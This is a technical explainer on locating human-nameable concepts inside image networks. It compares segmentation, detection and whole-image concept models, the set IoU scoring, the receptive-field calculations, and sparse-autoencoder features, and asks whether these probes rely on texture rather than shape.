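# Locating concepts inside neural networks: segmentation models, detection models and the reliance on texture

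## Concepts, activation maps and the models that locate them

Concept analysis is a branch of explainable AI, the field that develops ways to inspect the inner workings of trained neural networks. Researchers choose a concept that people can name in a picture, such as "striped", "eye" or "leg", and test whether the intermediate layers of a network built for another task contain information about that concept. They usually train a second, much smaller model on the output of one layer. If the small model can mark the legs in new photographs, the layer contains information about legs.

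Safety motivates much of this work. A pedestrian detector outputs only a box around a person, but an engineer who has to vouch for it would like evidence that it also represents body parts such as heads and legs. That evidence is weaker if the small model finds legs by the weave of denim (texture, a local surface pattern) instead of by the outline of a leg and the arrangement of its parts (shape). *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, suggested that one kind of small model may be less prone to relying on texture than the usual kind.

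Schwalbe defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe and that a person could attach as a label to an image or a patch of one. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset called Broden with labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. A model's reliance on texture is a concern for objects and their parts, but a model should follow texture for a concept like "striped".

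### How a layer produces an activation map

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer, the main component of most of the networks in this literature, applies small blocks of weights called kernels to this grid. The kernel slides across the input, and at each position the computer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). A 3 × 3 kernel on a colour image has 27 weights and produces one number per position. The weights are the same at every position, so a kernel that responds to a vertical edge in one corner of the image also responds to it elsewhere.

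Each kernel produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, so a layer with 64 kernels produces a stack of 64 channels. The network typically then sets negative values to zero, and the next layer applies its own kernels to the whole stack. This stack is the layer's activation map. Its grid follows the layout of the image, with one number per channel at each position.

The map is usually coarser than the image, because kernels can move in steps of more than one place and because pooling layers replace each small block of values with its maximum or average. For an input *i* places wide, a kernel of width *k*, a step of *s* and *p* zeros added at each edge, the output width is

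$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

For an image 224 pixels wide, a kernel of width 3, one zero of padding at each edge and steps of 2, the output width is 112. Halving this four more times gives a width of 7.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on visualising what networks compute, depicts the activation map as a cube, with two axes for the place in the image and a third for the channel. A position is one column of that cube, a single place in the grid with its vector of channel values. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the later layers have a 14 × 14 grid with 1,024 channels, and the last ones have a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048. The last grid therefore covers the whole image with only 49 positions. Papers in this field tend to call a position an "activation map pixel", which is easily confused with an image pixel. Neighbouring positions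 in the last grid are 32 image pixels apart, and each position's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, is wider than that.

Some channels correspond to things people can name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives "floppy ear", "dog snout" and "fur" as examples from GoogLeNet, another image classifier. The first two are parts and the third is a texture, and all three can be active in the same vector at a position on a dog's head.

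### A small model on a frozen network

Bau and colleagues looked at channels one at a time and scored how well each picked out each concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found that weighted combinations of channels did better on average than the best single channel, and later methods mostly work with combinations. Write **a** for the vector at one position and **w** for a list of weights of the same length. A linear concept model computes

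$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{a} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where **w** · **a** is the sum of each channel value times its weight, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model predicts the concept wherever *p* exceeds one half.

To train the probe, researchers run labelled images through the network, record the activations, and adjust **w** and *b* until the predictions best fit the labels. They keep the network "frozen", meaning that they don't change its own weights. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers, which take a reading without changing what they measure.

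The weights **w** are the concept vector. The activations for which **w** · **a** + *b* equals zero form a flat boundary between "concept" and "no concept". The vector **w** is perpendicular to that boundary, so it gives the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named these vectors "concept activation vectors" and used them to test whether a small step along the "striped" direction raises a network's score for "zebra". A concept model alone cannot show this, because a layer may hold information that the rest of the network ignores.

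The model is kept simple for two reasons. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can add information about the image, so whatever a late layer holds about a lion was already in the pixels. A sufficiently powerful model could therefore find the lion in the raw pixels, and its success on a late layer would reveal little about the network. A linear model can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so it succeeds only if the network has already put the information into a form that such a sum can pick out. In their measurements on ResNet-50, which fit this argument, the error of linear models trained to predict the network's object classes fell from 77% to 51% over six successive blocks with 1,024 channels each. Schwalbe adds that a complicated concept model would itself need explaining.

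A good score from the linear model does not prove that training put the concept in the network. Alain and Bengio also tested a small network for handwritten digits before it had any training, and its random layers alone cut the linear model's error from 8% to 2%. The vector for a concept also differs between training runs, as Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) note in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, and they average over several runs to make the result more stable.

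### Two meanings of "locating" and two of "detection"

Locating a concept can mean finding its direction in a layer's activation space, which is the same for every image, or finding where it appears in a particular image. A linear concept model can do both if it applies the same vector at every position and maps the scores. Some methods find only the direction. Schwalbe uses "concept localization" for all supervised methods that work on an already trained network, including those that don't show where the concept appears in an image.

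"Segmentation" and "detection" are ambiguous too. Engineers train whole networks to segment images (label every pixel) or detect objects (draw boxes around them). A concept model that segments or detects is instead a small model attached to a network that may have been trained for any task. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) attached segmentation concept models to two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and an object detector, Mask R-CNN. The distinction matters for texture because a network could encode both the outline of a leg and the fabric over it, and the concept model could then rely on either.

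### Three kinds of concept model

Concept models differ in how much of the activation map they read and in what they predict.

A segmentation concept model normally scores each position separately, using the same vector at every position. Enlarging the resulting coarse grid of scores to the size of the image gives a mask, a map of which pixels belong to the concept. This design, from Fong and Vedaldi, needs training images in which someone has outlined the concept.

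A detection concept model reads a window, meaning a block of neighbouring positions, and predicts whether the concept is centred there. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, introduced this kind of model for digits on traffic signs, with a window large enough to cover a whole digit. The concept vector has a weight for every channel at every position in the window, so the model can weigh the top of the window differently from the bottom. But, as Schwalbe points out, researchers can no longer compare the vectors of two concepts if their windows differ in size.

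A whole-image concept model takes the full activation map as input and predicts only whether the image contains the concept. Kim and colleagues flattened the map into one long vector and fit a linear classifier to it. Each image needs only a yes-or-no label, and some of their experiments used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. Fong and Vedaldi also trained a yes-or-no version, but they first averaged each channel over all positions. Their model therefore has one weight per channel and no information about the spatial arrangement of the activations.

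For a map of 14 × 14 positions and 1,024 channels, the sizes compare as follows (leaving out the constant *b*):

| Concept model | Reads | Predicts | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | one position | a mask | 1,024 |
| Detection, 3 × 3 window | nine positions | whether the concept is centred there | 9,216 |
| Whole-image, flattened map | all 196 positions | yes or no | 200,704 |

A model with more weights can more easily memorise its training images, and Alain and Bengio warn of this for layers with very many values.

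These pairings are customary but not required. Schwalbe's tables classify each method's input separately from its output, and they include methods that take a window as input and output a mask.

### Scoring a mask

The standard score for a mask is intersection over union, or IoU. It divides the area that the predicted and true masks share by the area that at least one of them covers, so a perfect match scores 1 and two masks that never touch score 0. Bau and colleagues pooled this over a dataset, in what later papers call set IoU. With *M* for the predicted mask and *L* for the true mask of each image *x*,

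$$\text{set IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}.$$

Suppose two images are each a grid of 8 × 8 cells. A nearby head fills a 4 × 4 block in the first, and a distant head fills a 2 × 2 block in the second. In both, the model predicts a block of the right size but one cell too far to the right.

| | True cells | Predicted cells | Shared | Covered by either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
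| Nearby head | 16 | 16 | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Distant head | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Both pooled (set IoU) | 20 | 20 | 14 | 26 | 0.54 |

The same one-cell error lowers the distant head's score far more, because a one-cell strip is half of a small block but only a quarter of a large one. This illustrates Schwalbe's warning that set IoU penalises errors on small objects more. A coarse activation map makes the problem worse. If one position stands for a 4 × 4 block of cells and the model can only switch whole positions on or off, the distant head can score at most 4/16, or 0.25.

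Pooling partly hides the effect because the large head supplies most of the area. If the model had missed the distant head entirely, the set IoU would have dropped only from 0.54 to 0.50. The full penalty appears when a score covers only small things, such as eyes or the people in a test set of distant figures. A lower set IoU for eyes than for legs therefore does not prove that the network represents legs better. Scores in this literature are generally low, and Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a concept detector if its score exceeded 0.04.

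The score also misses some texture-related errors because Fong and Vedaldi sum only over images that contain the concept. For example, a leg model's score does not fall when the model fires on a denim jacket in a picture without legs.

### The suggestion about detection

In section 7 of the 2022 review, Schwalbe lists more work on detection approaches as a possible research direction. She writes that it "may be promising to enable less texture-focused localization" because these approaches use "more concept information (more than one activation map pixel)". The contrast is with segmentation, which implies that the usual segmentation concept model uses less concept information and is more prone to focus on texture.

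Schwalbe offers this as a proposal for research, without an experiment or citation, in a paragraph about combinations of properties that few people have tried. Rabold and colleagues had stated more firmly that a window large enough to cover the whole concept "avoids a focus on local patterns", but they did not compare window sizes to check this.

The reason given also concerns the window and has little to do with predicting a centre, because a segmentation concept model that read nine positions instead of one would have the same extra information. The suggestion holds only if a window contains information about a concept's shape that single positions lack, and if a model trained on windows uses that information even when texture would be enough to fit the labels.

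## Segmentation: judging one position at a time

How much a window could add depends on how much a concept model can already get from single positions. The standard segmentation design, which dates from 2017 and 2018, scores each position of the activation map separately. Many newer methods do the same, including some that learn their concepts without labels.

### One channel and a threshold

In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues trained no concept model and instead used each channel of a layer as a finished one:

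1. They ran every image in the Broden dataset through the network and recorded the channel's value at every position.
2. They set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these values exceeded.
3. They enlarged the channel's grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new values as weighted averages of the nearest old ones.
4. They marked every pixel whose value reached the threshold.
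5. They computed the set IoU between these marks and the labelled mask of each concept, and named the channel after the best match if the score passed their cut-off of 0.04.

The threshold helps explain why such a low score counted as a match, because it leaves each channel marking roughly 0.5% of the total area. If a concept covers 5% of the total area, a channel that marks nothing except the concept still scores only 0.005/0.05, or 0.1.

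Broden combines five older datasets and contains more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts. Objects, parts and materials have pixel-level masks, and software assigned every pixel one of eleven colour names. A single pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The 47 textures and 468 scenes have no masks, because their labels apply to whole images.

Bau and colleagues summed each score only over images with at least one label from the same category as the concept, which affects what a channel's name means. For "leg", a part, the sum includes pictures of other parts, so a channel that also responds to denim jackets in those pictures scores lower. For "chequered", a texture, the sum includes only texture pictures, so responding to windows in street scenes doesn't lower the score. The resulting name can be ambiguous. People who looked at the strongest responses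 of one channel in AlexNet's fourth layer called it a window detector, while the method matched it with "chequered", and a grid of window panes fits both descriptions.

Detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and the fifth had more detectors for objects and parts. The mix also depended on the training task. Versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, for example to colour grey pictures, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that recognising textures may be enough for a task like colouring.

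They also rotated the activation space at random, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. Low scores for every channel are therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a concept, since a weighted sum of the channels could still recover it.

Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, took a step towards such sums. For each concept in each photograph, they picked channels one by one, each time adding the one that most improved the overlap with the concept's mask, and stopped when the gain fell to 0.01 or less. The average overlap was 0.315, across 370 concepts in 800 photographs. These scores are optimistic because they used the same mask to choose the channels and to score them. Even so,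 the channels they picked for "chair" in a bedroom photograph covered most of the chair but also responded to lines and texture patterns on the wall and floor around it.

### A weighted sum of all channels

Fong and Vedaldi replaced the choice of channels with a learned weight for each one. Their model, Net2Vec, first uses the 0.5% threshold to turn every channel value into a one or a zero. At position *i* it then computes

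$$M_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[a_{i,k} > T_k]\Big),$$

where $a_{i,k}$ is the value of channel *k*, $T_k$ is that channel's threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In software this weighted sum is a 1 × 1 convolution, meaning a kernel that covers a single position.

To train the weights, Fong and Vedaldi minimised a loss that compares the predicted mask *M* with the true mask *L*, pixel by pixel:

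$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\alpha \, M L + (1-\alpha)(1-M)(1-L)\big],$$

averaged over the training images. The first term rewards high scores on the concept and the second rewards low scores on the background. The number α is one minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. For a concept that covers 2% of the image, α is 0.98, and a concept pixel counts 49 times as much as a background pixel. Without this weighting, a model could do well by predicting background everywhere.

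Broden has masks for 682 concepts, none of which are textures or scenes. In AlexNet's first layer, the learned sum did at least as well as the best single channel for 91.6% of these concepts. The share fell steadily to 75.7% in the fifth layer. Most of the exceptions had fewer than 100 training images or covered less than 1% of the picture. Fong and Vedaldi also limited how many of the fifth layer's 256 channels the model could use. Scores peaked at 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. They blame unstable training for the decline beyond 8.

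The learned vectors hint at what the models respond to. Fong and Vedaldi compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The segmentation vector for "dog" was closest to those for "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). When they trained on whole-image labels instead, the nearest vectors were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). So the segmentation vector for "dog" is close to those for animals that look similar up close, while the whole-image vector is close to those for things that appear in the same picture. Dogs, cats and horses share fur and a four-legged build, so the similarity could come from texture or shape.

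Subtracting vectors is a little more informative. "Grass" minus "green" was closest to "earth" and "path", and "tree" minus "wood" was closest to "plant" and "flower". This suggests that the vectors for some objects include colour and material, though all of these similarities were below 0.4. The missing masks prevent the most direct comparison, which would be between the segmentation vectors for a part like "leg" and a texture like "woven".

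### Two channels and two kinds of leg model

A small example shows how a segmentation model can come to depend on texture. Like later versions of the method, it uses the linear model with a constant *b* and no threshold on the channels. Suppose a layer has only two channels. The first is high on woven fabric, and the second is high where the network detects a long, narrow outline. One leg model has the weights (4, 1) and the other has (1, 4), both with *b* = −3.

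| Position | Fabric | Outline | Score with weights (4, 1) | Score with weights (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg in jeans | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Bare leg | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Denim jacket | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Wall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For the jacket, the first model computes 4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 − 3 = 0.7. Because σ(0.7) is about 0.67, which is above one half, the model marks the jacket as a leg. It also misses the bare leg, while the second model gets all four positions right.

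Suppose the labelled pictures contain only walls and legs in jeans. Both models then produce the same mask and the same set IoU, so we can't use the score to choose between them. We would need pictures of bare legs or denim jackets to tell them apart.

### Shuffling the positions

The second model in this example can follow shape, even though it reads one position at a time, because the network has already put the outline into the second channel. A simple argument shows that a segmentation model can use shape only if the network has already put it into the channels.

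Number the positions of an activation map from 1 to *n*. Let *f* be the rule that turns the vector at one position into a score, so that $M_i = f(\mathbf{a}_i)$. Now shuffle the map, so that position *i* receives the vector that used to be at position π(*i*). The new score at position *i* is

$$M'_i = f(\mathbf{a}_{\pi(i)}) = M_{\pi(i)},$$

which is the old score of the position that the vector came from. The scores have moved around in exactly the same way as the vectors, and none of them has changed. If the positions on a leg end up scattered across the grid, the model still marks every one of them as leg.

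This argument does not require *f* to be linear. A deep network that reads one position at a time has the same limit, so making the concept model more powerful does not help unless it also reads more positions.

The limit also applies to training. If someone shuffles the map of each training image and its true mask in the same way, the errors are the same numbers in a different order. Their sum does not change, so training from the same starting point leads to the same weights. Training therefore cannot teach a model that a foot is below a knee.

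This is exact if researchers compare the scores with the true mask on the coarse grid. If they enlarge the scores first, as Fong and Vedaldi did, each pixel's score is a blend of the scores at neighbouring positions, so the layout has a small effect on the loss. But the blending uses fixed proportions and acts only on finished scores, so it can soften the edge of a mask but cannot detect how the parts of a leg fit together.

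Shuffling the activation map only moves existing vectors, whereas cutting up the photograph and rearranging the pieces would make the network compute new ones, and the outline channel might no longer respond. Each vector depends on a whole region of the image, its receptive field, so it can contain information about shape within that region. The shuffling argument therefore supports only part of the case for detection. A single position gives a concept model less information than a window, because it leaves out how the vectors are arranged. Whether the arrangement matters for a concept like "leg" depends on how much information about the outline each vector already contains.

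### Repairing the scores for body parts

Poor training can also make a concept look absent from a layer. Schwalbe found this in 2021 when applying Net2Vec to legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes. The original method had average set IoU scores below 0.05 for parts, and the repeat run confirmed them. A model can get such a score by predicting an all-white mask, in which every pixel counts as the concept. The score then equals the share of the image that the concept covers, because the overlap is the whole true mask and the union is the whole image. A part that covers 3% of the image would score 0.03.

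The Net2Vec loss does little to discourage such masks. Let *s* be the share of the image that the concept covers, so that α = 1 − *s*, and let the model predict the same value *m* at every pixel. The average loss is

$$-\big[(1-s)\,s\,m + s\,(1-s)(1-m)\big] = -s(1-s).$$

The *m* cancels out, which means that an all-white mask, an all-black mask and a uniform grey one all have the same loss.

Fong and Vedaldi call their loss a weighted cross-entropy, but the formula lacks the logarithm that standard cross-entropy has. Without it, a confident but wrong prediction at a pixel produces almost no correction instead of a strong one, because σ is nearly flat at both ends. A model that has drifted to an all-white mask can therefore get stuck there.

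Schwalbe replaced this with the Dice loss, which measures overlap directly:

$$1 - \frac{2\sum M L}{\sum M + \sum L}.$$

A perfect mask has a loss of 0. For a concept that covers 1% of the image, an all-white mask has a loss of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Other settings changed too:

| Setting | Net2Vec | Schwalbe's version |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | weighted, without logarithm | Dice |
| Optimiser (the rule for updating weights) | stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
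| Images per update | 64 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Passes through the data | 30 | at most 5 |
| Threshold on channels | top 0.5% | none |

Dropping the threshold did not noticeably change the scores, and it removed the need to hold the whole dataset's activations in memory.

With these settings, scores for parts on AlexNet and VGG16 rose well above the Net2Vec baseline, so comparing segmentation models with detection models would be unfair if the segmentation models used the original settings. Schwalbe then trained models on a larger set of body parts from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The predicted masks clearly followed the true ones, except for hands and feet in the two smaller networks. Mask R-CNN, the largest network, did much better than the others, and later layers generally did best despite their coarser grids.

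The labels in this experiment call for some caution in drawing conclusions about texture. MS COCO marks people's joints, so Schwalbe drew the masks for legs and arms as lines between joints, and those for hands, feet and eyes as dots. Where a person's height could be estimated, the lines were 2.5% as wide as the person was tall. On someone 200 pixels tall, a leg is a strip 5 pixels wide that leaves out most of the limb's edges. Such labels do not require a model to find the outline of a leg, though the effect may be small because a position in a coarse layer covers more than the strip.

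### One vector for each image

Net2Vec assumes that one vector can represent a concept in every image. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) drops this assumption and trains one vector per image to separate the concept from the background in that image. The model is otherwise almost the same as Net2Vec, with a 1 × 1 convolution and the same kind of loss, but its weights start at zero and it applies no threshold to the channels.

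They tested six networks, three of them built on transformers. A transformer processes an image as a list of patches, each with its own vector. Arranging these vectors by the patches' positions in the image gives a grid that works like an activation map. The shuffling argument applies to this grid too, because the concept model still processes one patch at a time.

The main comparison used 3,212 masks of people, vehicles and animals from MS COCO. The table gives the range of average IoU scores across the networks and layers tested.

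| Concept model | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| Best single channel | 0.15–0.25 |
| Learned sum of 16 channels | 0.19–0.37 |
| Learned sum of all channels (Net2Vec) | 0.33–0.59 |
| Average of all local vectors | 0.14–0.47 |
| Average of the best-matching cluster of local vectors | 0.42–0.61 |
| Local vector, on its own image | 0.52–0.75 |

The last row measures fit, since each vector was scored on the image it came from. A linear model can probably overfit in layers with many more channels than positions, although Mikriukov and colleagues argue that it is too simple to do so. With 2,048 channels and a 7 × 7 grid, it can usually reproduce any pattern of 49 yes-or-no labels, even a meaningless one.

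Their results for DETR, an object detector, are consistent with this worry. Over three successive layers, the score of the local vectors fell from 0.75 to 0.68 and then 0.64, while the score of the single shared vector rose from 0.45 to 0.56 and then 0.59. Between the first two of these layers, DETR compresses its 2,048 channels to 256. Mikriukov and colleagues think the compression erases information, but a vector with fewer weights is also harder to fit to a single image.

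The vectors are more useful for showing how varied a concept is inside a network. When Mikriukov and colleagues grouped the vectors for "car" by similarity, the two object detectors had separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. For body parts, by contrast, Schwalbe found that vectors trained on people of different sizes were mostly similar, with cosine similarities to the shared vector above 0.7 in the best layers. The difference may come from the concepts or from the method, because a vector from one image also reflects the car's surroundings.

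A local vector can also rely on texture. Mikriukov and colleagues give the example of a cat on a sofa, where fluffiness might be enough to tell the cat from its background. A vector trained on that image alone need not represent the cat's outline. They also tested photographs of capybaras, which were not in the networks' training data, and found that the capybara vectors were sometimes grouped with bear vectors. Most bears in MS COCO have brown fur, but bears and capybaras also have similarly bulky bodies, so this result doesn't show which feature the vectors share.

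### Features learned without labels

Sparse autoencoders have become a popular alternative to concept models that need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of features while using only a few of them at a time. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used the form

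$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}))\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}.$$

Here **a** is the vector at one position, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest values. Each number in **z** is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in activation space. This direction is used like a concept vector, except that nobody chose the concept in advance.

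Tinaz and colleagues applied this to Stable Diffusion, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. They trained the autoencoder on each position separately and then named its features much as Network Dissection names channels. A feature received an object's name if its active area overlapped the object's mask with an IoU above 0.5. They used these names to predict where each object in the prompt would appear in the finished picture. At the first step, when the model's output still showed nothing recognisable, the predicted masks reached an IoU of about 0.26.

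In a further experiment, strengthening the "book" features in one quarter of the grid and suppressing them elsewhere during the early steps made the book appear in that quarter. The features therefore influence where an object goes, which a mask score alone could not show. The naming step is still ambiguous, however, because a feature that responds to fur would be named "dog" if dogs were the only furry things in the images.

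Reading positions separately remains common in 2026. *ESSI* (2026) encodes each patch of an image generator's activations separately with a sparse autoencoder. It then uses masks from the segmentation model SAM 3 to sort the patches into those inside and outside a concept. A patch counts as inside if the mask covers more than half of its pixels.

*CFM* (2026) also encodes each patch separately, in the image and text model CLIP, but first smooths the patch vectors with a 3 × 3 convolution. Because smoothing uses neighbouring patches, the shuffling argument applies only to later steps. Smoothing can make a patch's vector more consistent with its neighbours', but it does not test whether the patches form a particular shape.

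Masks from sparse autoencoders have visible faults. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) shows a "chair" feature from an ordinary autoencoder that spills into the surroundings, and a "banana" feature that covers only scattered pieces of the fruit. Adding training loss terms that encourage structure gave more complete masks and a higher IoU in every example shown, though there are only a handful.

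Some features do not correspond to any place in the image. Researchers often explain a feature by showing the patches where it is strongest, but *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this can fail in vision transformers, where some features do not reflect what is visible in those patches. A transformer can pass information between distant patches, so the vector at one position may describe something elsewhere in the image.

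## What one position can see

The receptive field of a single position in an activation map can cover much of the image. In VGG16, it is 3 pixels wide in the first layer and 212 pixels wide after the last pooling layer. The case for windows, however, depends on a single position covering only a small part of the image. In the 2021 study of body parts, Schwalbe wrote that a 1 × 1 kernel gives each prediction "a spatial context of one pixel", meaning one position in the activation map. This may be too small for large concepts and for layers with a fine grid, and it may lead to a texture bias.

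### Calculating the receptive field

To find the size of a receptive field, we track two numbers from layer to layer. One is its width *r*, and the other is the spacing *j*, the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions. For layer *l*, with a kernel of width $k_l$ and a step of $s_l$,

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = s_l\, j_{l-1},$$

starting from $r_0 = j_0 = 1$ for the image itself. The kernel reads $k_l$ neighbouring positions of the layer below. The first of them contributes its whole receptive field, and each of the others adds a strip $j_{l-1}$ pixels wide. Pooling layers follow the same rule as convolutions.

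*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) derives this recursion but calls the result the "effective receptive field", a name that most other authors use for something else. Padding does not appear in the formula. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) explains that padding does not change the field's size, but that part of the field falls on the added zeros when a position is near the edge.

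VGG16 has thirteen 3 × 3 convolutions with steps of 1, in five groups that each end in 2 × 2 pooling with steps of 2. The first convolution has a receptive field of 1 + 2 = 3 pixels and the second has 3 + 2 = 5. Pooling raises the receptive field to 6 and doubles the spacing between neighbouring positions, so each convolution in the next group adds 4 pixels instead of 2. The table shows the four layers in which Schwalbe trained concept models, with all widths in image pixels.

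| VGG16 layer | Spacing | One position | 3 × 3 window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th convolution | 2 | 14 | 18 |
| 7th convolution | 4 | 40 | 48 |
| 10th convolution | 8 | 92 | 108 |
| 13th convolution | 16 | 196 | 228 |

Schwalbe assumed that a leg is about 0.3 times as high and 0.1 times as wide as the person is tall. On someone 200 pixels tall, a leg would be 60 pixels high and 20 pixels wide. A position in the 4th convolution covers less than the width of the leg, so a segmentation model there cannot respond to the leg's whole outline, whatever its weights. In the 10th convolution, a position at the knee covers the entire leg, but one at the ankle does not, because its receptive field extends only 46 pixels upwards. This matters because a segmentation model has to mark the ankle too. In the 13th convolution, the receptive field extends 98 pixels in each direction, which is enough to cover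 the whole leg from any position on it.

A small window adds little area to what a single position can see. In the 13th convolution, a 3 × 3 window contains nine times as many numbers as a single position but widens the view only from 196 to 228 pixels. It mostly adds overlapping views of the same pixels from neighbouring centres, which may help a concept model detect how parts are arranged. In the 4th convolution, where context is missing, a 3 × 3 window is still too small. Covering a 60-pixel leg there would take a window 24 positions high.

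Deeper networks have much larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues calculated that the receptive field in the last layer of ResNet-50 is 483 pixels wide. If the image is 224 pixels wide, even the receptive field of a position in the corner of the grid covers the whole image.

### Two ways to measure a window

The traffic-sign classifier of Schwalbe and Schels is small enough to work through completely. Its images are 48 × 48 pixels, and each of its first blocks has one 3 × 3 convolution followed by 2 × 2 max pooling. If the convolutions move in steps of 1 and the pooling in steps of 2, the recursion gives:

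| Layer | Receptive field | Spacing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1st convolution | 3 | 1 |
| 1st pooling | 4 | 2 |
| 2nd convolution | 8 | 2 |
| 2nd pooling | 10 | 4 |
| 3rd convolution | 18 | 4 |
| 3rd pooling | 22 | 8 |

Schwalbe and Schels placed a window 3 positions wide and 4 high in "the activation map of the third convolutional layer". They do not specify whether this map comes before or after the block's pooling, or whether the convolutions use padding. Before pooling, the window's receptive field is 18 + 2 × 4 = 26 pixels wide and 18 + 3 × 4 = 30 high. After pooling, it is 38 × 46 pixels, about three quarters of the image.

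They chose the window so that its receptive field would cover a complete digit, since a "3" and a "5" have the same lower half. But they measured this field by scaling the window up to the image. That doesn't give the receptive field, because it divides the image evenly among the positions, as if each one depended only on its own tile. If padding keeps the convolutions from shrinking the grid, the grid has 12 × 12 positions before the third pooling and 6 × 6 after it, so the tiles are 4 or 8 pixels wide.

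| | Before third pooling | After third pooling |
|---|---|---|
| One position, scaled up | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
| One position, receptive field | 18 × 18 | 22 × 22 |
| Window, scaled up | 12 × 16 | 24 × 32 |
| Window, receptive field | 26 × 30 | 38 × 46 |

The difference affects how we interpret their finding that a window was necessary. Suppose a digit just fits the scaled-up window. If the window was read before pooling, the digit is at most 12 × 16 pixels, and a single position centred on it covers all of it. If the window was read after pooling, the digit could be as large as 24 × 32, which is too big for one position to cover. A window might therefore have been necessary even if single positions covered the whole digit, because they may not have encoded it in a form that a linear model could use.

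Scaling up the grid can also misplace a position. Without padding, the third convolution produces only an 8 × 8 grid, and the receptive field of its leftmost position is centred about 6 pixels to the right of the centre of that position's tile. In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues corrected for such shifts by anchoring the enlarged grid at the centres of the receptive fields, but Fong and Vedaldi skipped this step in Net2Vec to save time.

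### Most of the influence comes from the centre

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more influence than those near the edge because they can reach the position by more routes. With two layers of kernels 3 wide, the field is 5 pixels wide. The middle pixel has three routes to the output, its neighbours have two each, and the outermost pixels have one each. In the third convolution of the traffic-sign classifier, a central pixel has 81 routes and a corner pixel has one. These counts are only a rough guide, because max pooling passes on only the largest value in each block.

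Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible influence. To measure it, they calculate how much the output at a central position changes when each image pixel changes slightly. For *n* layers with equal weights, kernels of width *k* and steps of 1, they proved that the influence approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of

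$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

With 20 layers of 3 × 3 kernels, the full field is 41 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence along each axis comes from the central 15. With 80 layers, the full field is 161 pixels wide and that central band is only 29, so quadrupling the depth only doubles the effective width. The same calculation extends to VGG16 if we multiply each layer's variance by the square of the spacing and treat pooling as averaging. The central band is then about 52 of 92 pixels in the 10th convolution and 106 of 196 in the 13th.

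Training changes a network's weights, so Luo and colleagues also measured two trained networks. One labelled street scenes and had a full receptive field 505 pixels across. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and 150 after. The other classified images of 32 × 32 pixels and had a full field of 74 × 74, but its effective field did not fill the image even after training. Both networks used skip connections, which let values bypass layers and which make the effective field smaller.

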